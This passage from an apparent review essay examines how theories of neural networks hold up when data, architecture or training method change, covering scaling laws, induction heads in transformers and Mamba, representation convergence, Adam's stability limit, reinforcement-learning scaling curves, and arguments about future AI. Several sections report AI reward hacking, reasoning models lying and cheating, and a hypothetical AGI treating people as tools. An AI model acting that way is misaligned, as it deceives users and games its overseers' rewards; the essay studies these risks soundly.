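The corrected law makes a shortage of text more likely. A model trained with 10,000 times Chinchilla's computation would need about 17 trillion tokens under the older exponent and 140 trillion under the newer one. If the supply stops at 1.4 trillion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the refitted constants predicts that the loss can't fall below 1.89, however large the model. They assumed that a model never sees the same text twice, so the formula doesn't cover what a second pass would add.

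The 2020 study did cover repeated text. A full training run there processed 131 billion tokens, but the largest data set had only 23 billion, so the model went through it almost six times. For limited data, with training stopped before the test loss got worse, Kaplan and colleagues proposed

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.8} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{0.095},$$

where $D$ is the size of the data set and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are constants. In this formula, the value of extra data depends on the size of the model. Doubling the data from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 2% for a model with 1 billion weights, but by less than 0.1% for one with 10 million. In the 2022 formula, the same doubling lowers the loss by about 0.10 whatever the size of the model, which seems less plausible for a very small one.

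*Skaling* (2026), subtitled "Chinchilla's Exponents Meet Kaplan's Coupling", combines part of the 2020 work with the 2022 formula that replaced it, and the result often predicts better than the 2022 formula alone. On one full set of training runs, its error was 0.47 when extrapolating to larger models, compared with 1.48 for the 2022 formula, and 0.88 when extrapolating to more data, compared with 1.98. The two formulas did about equally well on the furthest extrapolations.

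Porian and colleagues report that Muennighoff and others also built the 2022 formula into their law for training that is short of both computation and data. Repeating text may change the constants. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues, who got 0.518 on the same collection, suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of it. If they are right, the power law still held when text was repeated, but with a different exponent. This is a conjecture about an experiment they did not run.

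The value of $E$ depends on how predictable the text is, and synthetic text, which models write, may well be more or less predictable than human text. Kaplan and colleagues describe a simple case in which adding random tokens to every training passage raises the loss by a constant but leaves the model no worse at predicting the rest. A builder who switches to synthetic text therefore has to measure $E$ again, and a lower loss on that text needn't mean a better model.

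A fairer test is the loss on human text that the model has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on other sources, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on these sources differed from the loss on web pages by a roughly constant amount, so improvement on one kind of human text carried over to others. Improvement on synthetic text might not carry over to human text, especially if the model that wrote the synthetic text left out things that people write about, and only experiments can determine how much is lost.

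### Predicting the constants

These cases would worry theorists less if they could calculate the new constants in advance. They have made a start on the division of computation between model size and data. Porian and colleagues cite two theoretical papers from 2024, by Paquette and others and by Jeon and Van Roy, that derive an exponent of 0.5 in simplified settings. Paquette and others conjecture that the value is part of a universal pattern. But both papers came out after Hoffmann and colleagues had measured 0.5, so they explain the value but did not predict it.

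The exponents of the loss itself are harder to explain. They don't look like the simple fractions that an elementary argument might produce. Some theorists trace them to the number of dimensions along which the data vary, and others to power laws in the tasks that make up the data, or to the way networks represent many features with few units. No theory yet predicts the exponents reliably from first principles. Simon and colleagues regard doing so as the decisive test of such theories, and they mention recent progress by Cagnetta and others.

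If the one-weight network's factor is written as $1-2x^2\eta$ for any input $x$, its law still holds when the input changes, because the law includes the data. A theory that derived $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from measurable properties of text could likewise hold when the text changes, and builders would not need hundreds of new training runs to find the constants.

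## What becomes of a theory when the architecture changes

New data mostly changes a theory's constants, but a new architecture may remove the parts of the network the theory describes. For example, a claim about attention heads does not apply to a network without attention.

Claims about networks depend on architecture to different degrees. These four could all be true of one language model:

| Kind of claim | Example | What another network needs for the claim to apply |
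|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | An attention head in layer 5 finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the present one | Attention heads |
| Function | The network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens and looks them up later | Some way to store and retrieve tokens |
| Representation | The network treats "dog" as more like "wolf" than like "lorry" | Internal activity that researchers can record |
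| Behaviour | Given the string ABCAB, the network predicts C | Inputs and outputs |

The table orders claims by what must be true of a network for them to make sense. A claim about behaviour makes sense for any network but may be false of the next one, so only experiments can show which kinds of claim remain true when the architecture changes.

### How an induction head works

In a transformer, every token in the input has its own list of numbers, which each layer updates. Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head gives a score $s_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights

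$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

If one position scores 5 and four others score 0, the head takes 97% of its information from the first.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, uses the string ABCAB, which should continue with C. The induction head needs help from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position the token just before it:

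| Position | Token | Token copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The induction head at position 5 then attends to position 3, because it is the only position whose copied token is B. The head reads the token there, C, and makes the model more likely to predict C. This procedure works for any tokens A, B and C, so the model can use it to continue a name that never appeared in the training text.

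One layer of attention isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the token to be copied and the token that must attend to it share no information at the start. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirmed this in small models on a similar task, where single-layer models failed. In a two-layer model, the first layer's heads became previous-token heads and the second layer's became induction heads, just as the loss dropped.

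### The same task without attention

Even a change within attention can shift which layers contain induction heads. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a language model with multi-head latent attention, in which the heads of a layer read from a shared, compressed summary of each token. It found five induction heads among 192, all in layer 12, whereas earlier work had found them spread over several layers in ordinary transformers. Previous-token heads still came first, in layers 1 to 5, so the two-step account held, but a theory that also specified which layers contain the induction heads would have been wrong.

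Mamba, a language model architecture, has no attention heads at all. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, but Mamba has to carry what it needs in a state $h$ of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i).$$

A short convolution produces $c_i$ by blending the current token with the three before it. $F_a$ sets how much of each number in the old state to keep, and $F_b$ sets what to add.

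In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced how a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters continues a repeated sequence. They ran the model on an altered string, copied one internal quantity from that run into a run on the original string, and measured how far the correct answer's score fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score most. Replacing it in layer 20 had a smaller effect, and replacing it in most other layers had almost no effect. Within layer 17, the input that mattered came from the position just after the pair to be remembered. In ABCAB, the pair is BC and that position is the second A, where the convolution still covers both B and C. Mamba stores the pair there and uses the final B to retrieve C.

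In Mamba, the convolution does the job of a transformer's previous-token head, and the state does the job of the induction head. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, though they call the comparison qualitative. They can't explain why Mamba delays storing the pair by one token.

But some of this agreement is unavoidable. Any network that can continue ABCAB for arbitrary tokens must somehow record that C followed B and find that record when B appears again. A functional claim this general holds across architectures largely because the task requires it.

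The more specific parts of the attention account do not carry over. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that one-layer recurrent models, which carry a state from token to token, can solve a recall task on which one-layer attention plateaus. So the need for two layers comes from attention rather than from the task. Mamba can plausibly manage with one because each of its layers contains both a convolution and a state. Training can also differ. Induction heads tend to form suddenly, but Hyena, another architecture in the study, improved smoothly until it solved the task.

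### Moving the methods

Researchers can also apply their existing methods to a new architecture and make new findings there. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent architecture. For one of the methods, they trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas for predicting the right answer from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob.

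Each probe's score is how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. One probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on a transformer of similar size, and another scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. A related method for detecting unusual behaviour did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer. Steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity to encourage some behaviour, changed the probability of that behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. The remaining method, which reads a provisional prediction from each layer, also worked.

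These methods transferred because each layer in Mamba, RWKV and transformers adds its output to a running total, which the methods read or change. They might not work on a future architecture without such a total. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace individual mechanisms, which would probably transfer less well.

Knowing how an old mechanism works can also help people design its replacement. *HydraHead* (2026) analysed what the attention heads in a trained model do and used the results to guide the design of a hybrid that mixes kinds of attention. A fair test of whether the analysis helped would compare that hybrid with one designed without it.

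### Comparing representations

Individual units are a poor basis for comparing networks. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between single units of Mamba and those of Pythia, a transformer. So they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent the 768 numbers at a layer as a combination of a few features out of 24,576. Many of these features respond to something recognisable. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

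| Pythia's features compared with those of | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained again from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with a retrained autoencoder | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the correlation between matched features by only 0.02 more than changing the random initialization did. However, the best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds only to a particular punctuation mark. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so the features that match most closely are the least informative. Both models were also trained on the same text, split into the same tokens.

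Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks that had less in common. Their measure works even when one network takes pictures and the other takes text. For each of $n$ pictures with captions, it lists the $k$ pictures that network A places nearest and the $k$ captions that network B places nearest to the matching caption. The score is the average share of items on both lists:

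$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues propose that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

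The overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, though, and the paper leaves open whether that is high or low. With 1,024 pairs and ten nearest neighbours for each item, two unrelated representations would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance, but it still means that more than eight of the ten neighbours differ on average.

They also give a mathematical reason for convergence. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of events that occur together from pairs chosen at random. In the best solution, the similarity of events $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

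$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If each event occurs in 10% of scenes and both occur in 5%, the similarity is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. The formula contains no term for the architecture. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, the overlap rose, as their argument predicts.

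### Whether the measure creates the convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. It gives even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of values each network uses per item. Researchers also usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, while a 24-layer and a 32-layer network have 768, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

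Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions. They repeated the calculation on many shuffles, including the choice of layers, and counted only the part of the real score above a level that shuffled data rarely reached. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

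*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks converge in global structure, not just in local neighbourhoods. For each network, the researchers joined all the items into a tree with the shortest total length, then checked whether the trees connected the same pairs. After the correction, this agreement also rose with capability, though it weakened when the lengths of the connections had to match.

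In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that about 88% of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour measure. They also question the correction. For one family of language models, correcting the best score over layers turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end, the corrected trend kept its sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

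Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the test set. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Koepke and others in which it collapsed on larger sets. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 items but only the nearest 0.01% of 100,000, so agreement on a larger set requires much finer distinctions. In some of Shi and colleagues' own tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. Networks of different designs thus seem to agree on rough neighbourhoods, but much less on fine detail. This claim has held up better than the stronger claim that they share a model of reality.

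### The same picture from the same noise

Diffusion models show the most striking agreement between architectures. They make a picture by removing random noise step by step, having learned in training to guess the clean picture behind a noisy one. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared seven of them, all trained on the small pictures of CIFAR10. They produced nearly the same picture from the same noise. This held across different architectures, losses and ways of adding noise, and whether a model learned from scratch or from another model. Simon and colleagues also show matching pictures from a transformer and two convolutional designs.

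Part of the reason is that the training objective has a single best solution. Suppose the training set contains only two pictures of one pixel each, with values −1 and 1, and the noise follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. For a noisy value $y$, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\hat{x}(y) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

At $y=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the best guess is 0.46. Any network that minimises the error completely must compute this function, whatever its architecture.

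That can't be the whole explanation. When $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1, the best guess at $y=0.5$ is 0.9999, which is almost exactly one of the training pictures. A perfect solution would therefore only reproduce its training set. Models that make new pictures must depart from that solution, and in the experiment they did so in nearly the same way, so they must share some bias that the objective doesn't supply. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have accurately predicted the behaviour of diffusion models by assuming that the models are biased towards local structure and can adapt to the geometry of images. Convolutional networks have locality built in, while a transformer presumably has to learn much of it from the pictures.

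Findings about a model's behaviour don't always carry over fully to a new architecture. Simon and colleagues state the power laws for loss only within an architectural family, and they say the exponents may depend on the architecture, so researchers may have to measure them again when it changes.

### Structure in the data or a narrow range of designs

Accounts of named mechanisms have held up worst when the architecture changed. Descriptions of general function, rough neighbourhoods and some kinds of behaviour have held up better. These descriptions should also hold for future architectures if they lasted because of the data, but may not if they lasted because the designs so far have been similar.

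The comparison between vision and language models is some evidence that the agreement comes from the data, since those networks learned from different kinds of input and still agreed more than expected by chance. Huh and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined part of a network trained on pictures of objects to part of one trained on pictures of places. The combined network worked well after they trained a simple layer to connect the parts. Because the data sets were different, the parts must have learned something common to both.

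These comparisons cover a narrow range of designs, however. In both Mamba and Pythia, each layer adds to a running total, and both models learned from the same text with the same training objective. Every network compared was trained by some form of gradient descent. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips. Either tendency could make networks similar even if the data did not.

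If builders keep only designs that suit current chips, the next architecture will probably share many parts with the present ones, so this selection is less of a problem for a theory that only has to cover the systems people use. It is a serious problem for anyone who claims that all capable learners must represent the world in one way.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by using the same data to train networks that perform equally well but share as few parts as possible. One network might have no running total, for instance. If the networks' features still matched about as well as those of two Pythia models, the narrow range of designs would be a much less likely explanation. Mamba comes close to passing this test, but it shares too much with a transformer to settle the question.

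## What becomes of a theory when the training method changes

Mamba and Pythia had the same training objective, so comparing them can't show how a theory fares when the training method changes. Builders have already replaced plain gradient descent with other update rules and added reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. Some researchers expect builders to also stop relying on a fixed collection of human data.

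### A new update rule

Under gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise to $2/\eta$ and stay there. But Adam, the usual choice for language models, changes the step in two ways. It follows a running average $m$ of recent gradients, known as momentum, and it divides each weight's step by a number $P$ that grows with the recent size of that weight's gradients. For a single weight with gradient $g$, the rule is

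$$m^{(t+1)} = \beta\, m^{(t)} + (1-\beta)\,g^{(t)}, \qquad w^{(t+1)} = w^{(t)} - \frac{\eta\, m^{(t+1)}}{P},$$

where $\beta$ is usually 0.9.

Because $P$ changes from step to step, the argument that led to $2/\eta$ no longer strictly applies. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, got round this by treating $P$ as constant over a short stretch of training. On a loss with curvature $k$, the borderline case is then the same as before: at each step the weight jumps to a point equally far on the other side of its best value. The gradients alternate in sign and largely cancel in the running average, which keeps only $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of their size, or a nineteenth if $\beta$ is 0.9. Training therefore becomes unstable only when

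$$\frac{k}{P} > \frac{2+2\beta}{(1-\beta)\,\eta} = \frac{38}{\eta}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam's limit on $k/P$ is 380,000, while gradient descent's limit on $k$ is 20,000. When $\beta=0$ and $P=1$, Adam reduces to gradient descent and its limit becomes $2/\eta$.

When a network has many weights, sharpness should be measured after rescaling each weight by its own $P$. Cohen and colleagues first froze $P$ at its values from the middle of a run and trained the same network again from scratch. The rescaled sharpness rose to $38/\eta$ and levelled off. It did the same under ordinary Adam, both in a simple network at every learning rate they tried and in three other image-recognition networks. They also tested eight adaptive update rules, and under each one the rescaled sharpness levelled off at or just above the threshold calculated for that rule.

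The reasoning therefore carried over to Adam, but the constant and one of the consequences did not. Gradient descent stays out of regions where the loss is very sharp, but Adam can enter them. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0001, the curvature $k$ is 1,000 and $P$ is 0.002, so that $k/P$ is 500,000. The weight starts to swing, which produces large gradients that raise $P$. Once $P$ reaches 0.003, $k/P$ is about 333,000 and the swings die down, although the curvature is still 1,000. Training can then move into a sharper region. Cohen and colleagues saw this cycle at a small learning rate, while at a larger one the sharpness itself also fell.

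Most of this evidence comes from training on the whole data set at every step. With small random batches, the rescaled sharpness tended to stay below the threshold, and smaller batches kept it lower. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives a similar condition and uses it to predict sudden jumps in the loss. The predictions were accurate in a one-dimensional test.

### From prediction to reward

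Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. It also changes the source of the training text, because the model learns from its own answers to problems that its builders choose. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded the correct ones. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

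A well-known theory of language models predates most of this training. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts that early writers on AI risk had argued over whether to build agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a writer called janus argued that language models are none of these and called them simulators. A program that applies the laws of physics can simulate a falling rock or a person with a goal, but the laws don't have the person's goal. In the same way, a pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of an honest or dishonest character without having that character's aims.

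What later training leaves of this account depends on the details. Astral Codex Ten describes ChatGPT as the same kind of model made to play one character. For one form of reinforcement learning, a short calculation supports that description. Suppose the builder gives answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and also penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities $p_0(y)$. With the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) at strength $b$, the best probabilities are

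$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the pretrained model was twice as likely to give one correct proof as another, it still is. The result is the old simulator with some texts made more likely, so the account needs only an extra term.

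Khatri and colleagues, however, left out the penalty, as other large training projects have. Without it, nothing in their objective keeps the model close to what it learned from human text, so the question is how far training actually moves it.

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that reinforcement learning has not changed language models very much. In his partly made-up example, a model with random weights might produce a difficult proof with probability $10^{-50}$, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a model that has also had reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Pretraining has then multiplied the probability by $10^{47}$, and later training by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of the change, which is less than the 99% Byrnes claims but still nearly all of it. The later training would matter more to a mathematician using the model, because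 it turns a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time.

However, an earlier project cited by Khatri and colleagues, ProRL, trained a small model for about 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and reported solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Such claims are hard to check because a strategy that looks new may only have been rare in the original model. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000.

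The simulators account also becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and OpenAI increased its own reinforcement learning more than tenfold between two generations of models. A tenfold increase at DeepSeek, with no extra pretraining, would have raised its figure to 37.5%. Byrnes views later training as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, but he accepts that this may stop being true at such scales. He already suspects that rewarding success by any means has made models more deceptive, based partly on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. He also notes that some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating, so better tasks might remove part of the problem.

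### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Pretraining laws don't describe this kind of training directly, because the result is a pass rate and cannot exceed 1. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R$ on 1,000 problems kept out of training:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is its ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights.

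In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the pass rates up to 100,000. They also fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger model and predicted its course up to 45,000. Three repeats of one smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These are good results, but the extrapolations cover only a factor of two or three, and the curve works only for recipes that train stably. Some of the variants they tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

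Despite its different shape, the new law resembles the old one when $C$ is far above $C_{\text{mid}}$. The shortfall from $A$ is then proportional to $C^{-B}$, so the curve is approximately a constant plus a power law, like Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining. But the exponent is much larger. For the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, $B$ is about 2, so doubling the computation removes about three quarters of the remaining shortfall. In pretraining, the exponent is about 0.17, so doubling the computation removes only about 11% of the loss above the minimum. Loss and pass rate are different quantities, but the difference in exponents explains why a reinforcement learning run levels off so much sooner.

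The two constants also mean different things. The minimum loss in pretraining reflects how unpredictable the text is, while the ceiling $A$ depends partly on the training recipe. In one test, $A$ rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the model's last layer used higher-precision arithmetic. Anyone who changes the recipe may therefore have to measure the ceiling again, even for the same model and problems.

Khatri and colleagues use their curve to apply the bitter lesson. A recipe that does better with a little compute may do worse with a lot, as the invented hand-built program did, and fitting $A$ and $B$ early can reveal this before the large run. For example, training on more problems at a time slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Here a descriptive theory helps builders choose methods that use computation well.

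The exact shape of the law is still in dispute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most budgets, and compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with every doubling. Both fitted the data very well, and both predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the computation, with more variation on coding and planning. An invented example shows why early data may not separate them. Let $R_0=0.20$, $A=0.60$, $B=2$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=4{,}000$:

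| GPU-hours | S-curve | Same gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The two laws give identical values in the first three rows but lead to opposite conclusions about whether a longer run is worthwhile. Neither can yet predict results for a new model size, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work. The form of the law changed with the training objective, but they kept the method used in pretraining research of fitting a curve to low-compute runs and extrapolating it.

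### Learning from experience

Sutton expects a larger change. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits language models with sweeping generality, which came from training on huge amounts of human data and fine-tuning on experts' examples and preferences. It predicts that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents this as a continuation of the bitter lesson. Training on human text may limit what a model can learn, much as training on human games seems to have limited AlphaGo, even though nobody writes the text into the model as rules.

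An agent of the kind Sutton wants never finishes training. Several theories assume that something stays fixed, and such an agent would keep changing it:

| Theory | What it holds fixed | What changes in an agent that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scaling laws | A body of text, and test text of a similar kind | The agent's own actions affect its data |
| The reinforcement learning curve | The model and the set of problems | New problems keep arriving |
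| Edge of stability | One loss for the whole run | The loss changes with the agent's situation |
| The simulators account | What the model learned before use | Each day's experience alters it |
| Findings about features and attention heads | The weights of a trained network | The weights may differ tomorrow |

Theories of the update rule need the least repair. Take the one-weight network with input 2 again, and let the best weight rise by 0.4 at every step, as in the drifting problems of the Alberta Plan. If $e$ is the weight's distance from its best value, then

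$$e^{(t+1)} = (1-8\eta)\,e^{(t)} - 0.4.$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance settles at −0.5, so the weight follows its target but never catches up. The old law still applies with an added term, and its limit of 0.25 on the learning rate is unchanged. A catalogue of what a network has learned has no comparable part that carries over, so researchers would have to check it again each time the agent learned something important.

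### Byrnes's argument about later AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to give way to "brain-like AGI", a kind of reinforcement learning system that nobody has invented yet. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that could, for example, found and run a large company without human help. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that people don't understand. He guesses that one gaming processor could train brain-like AGI from scratch. On this view, today's curves relating computation to performance are irrelevant to it.

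Byrnes argues against carrying over safety findings from language models to brain-like systems because the two would get their behaviour from different sources. In pretraining, a language model becomes more likely to write what people write in a given context, so it picks up kind behaviour from the text. He argues that a brain-like system wouldn't pick up behaviour this way from watching people. If it saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn what that person wants and what queuing leads to, but it wouldn't want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Its wants would come from its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that makes it care about people. Without such a function, he expects it to treat people as obstacles or tools, and to act kindly only when that serves its goals.

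The argument is plausible for an AI that learns from reward alone. Years of good behaviour by systems that learned from human text would be poor evidence about how that AI would behave. Continual learning adds another difficulty, because a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a safety test and work it out later.

It is much less certain that such an AI will come next. Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that a new approach might build on language models and inherit some of what they learned from text. One noted that several architectures match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might come from the approach as a whole, so the same observation could support Byrnes's view.

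*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a related argument that is harder to test. It accepts that language models don't contain scheming inner agents, but takes this as evidence that they won't become AGI rather than against the older fears. Someone who reasons this way can set aside any reassuring finding about present systems. To be easier to test, the position needs a prediction that present systems could refute, such as a limit on what language models will be able to do.

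Byrnes does not reject descriptive theory. He wants researchers to work out the safety of brain-like systems before anyone builds them, and he studies the brain for that purpose. His worries about reward also show that a theory can come back into use. In the 2010s, safety researchers collected cases of programs that earned reward without doing what their designers intended, such as one that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes complains that the subject went out of fashion once language models could follow instructions sensibly. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training those models, and the bugs that rewarded cheating are examples of the same problem.

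### Studying methods that builders may replace

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to this sort of doubt in 2016, before language models were prominent. He argued that work on aligning AI, or getting it to pursue what people want, should concentrate on "prosaic AGI", which is built from existing techniques without any new insight into how intelligence works. He claimed only that the chance of getting AGI this way was above 10%, but thought that was enough to justify the focus. Even if builders needed a new idea, they would probably keep many present techniques and the problems that come with them. Present techniques are also most likely to matter if powerful AI arrives soon, when there would be the least time to prepare.

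Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing which design will eventually be used. If they work only on the most likely design and give it a probability of 25%, their work has a one in four chance of fitting the design that is used, so knowing it in advance would make them at most four times as effective. Someone with Byrnes's views would accept the arithmetic and disagree mostly about the forecast, giving present methods a far lower probability. At 2%, the limit would be 50 times, and it would make sense to work on something else.

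Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a rough forecast from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, so the median estimate for an equally important advance is nine years from now, with a 25% chance within three. The essay uses these figures to warn that a new approach could come soon, but they also imply a 75% chance that theories of present systems have more than three years before such an advance. The rule doesn't account for the money and effort now going into AI, so it may well overestimate the wait.

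Three years is long enough for many theories to be useful. Khatri and colleagues compared recipes in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours before committing 100,000 to the best one. A developer who avoids one bad run of that size has benefited from the theory, even if reinforcement learning looks quite different by 2030. Safety findings about deployed models also matter while people are using those models, and Byrnes accepts that the models' good behaviour is some evidence about them. He warns of a later danger, that a company that has watched language models behave well for years might extend the same trust to a successor that never learned from human text.

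## Theorems about agents that assume nothing about training

A theorem that assumes nothing about training would also apply to a successor that never learned from human text. Theorists looking for such results assume only that a system does well at a range of tasks, regardless of who or what made it, and work out what else must be true of it.

### The good regulator theorem

A famous early attempt at such a theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Their examples of regulators include an airport control tower and the brain of a hunter aiming at a pheasant. They hoped the theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain must regulate many things to keep the animal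 alive.

In their setup, the system is in some state $S$, the regulator takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are and is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, $R=h(S)$.

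The proof is short. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes an action that leads to outcome 2. If outcome 1 is more common overall, always taking the action that leads to it makes the outcomes less varied. For example, going from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator's actions in any one state therefore all lead to the same outcome. It might still alternate between actions with the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters, but an optimal regulator without this needless complexity takes only one action in each state.

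This is much less than the title suggests. "Model" means only that the action is a fixed function of the state. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a regulator copying the state meets this definition. So does one that always takes the same action. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Low entropy is an odd definition of success, because a heating system that keeps a house at exactly −10 °C meets it as well as one that keeps the house at 20 °C.

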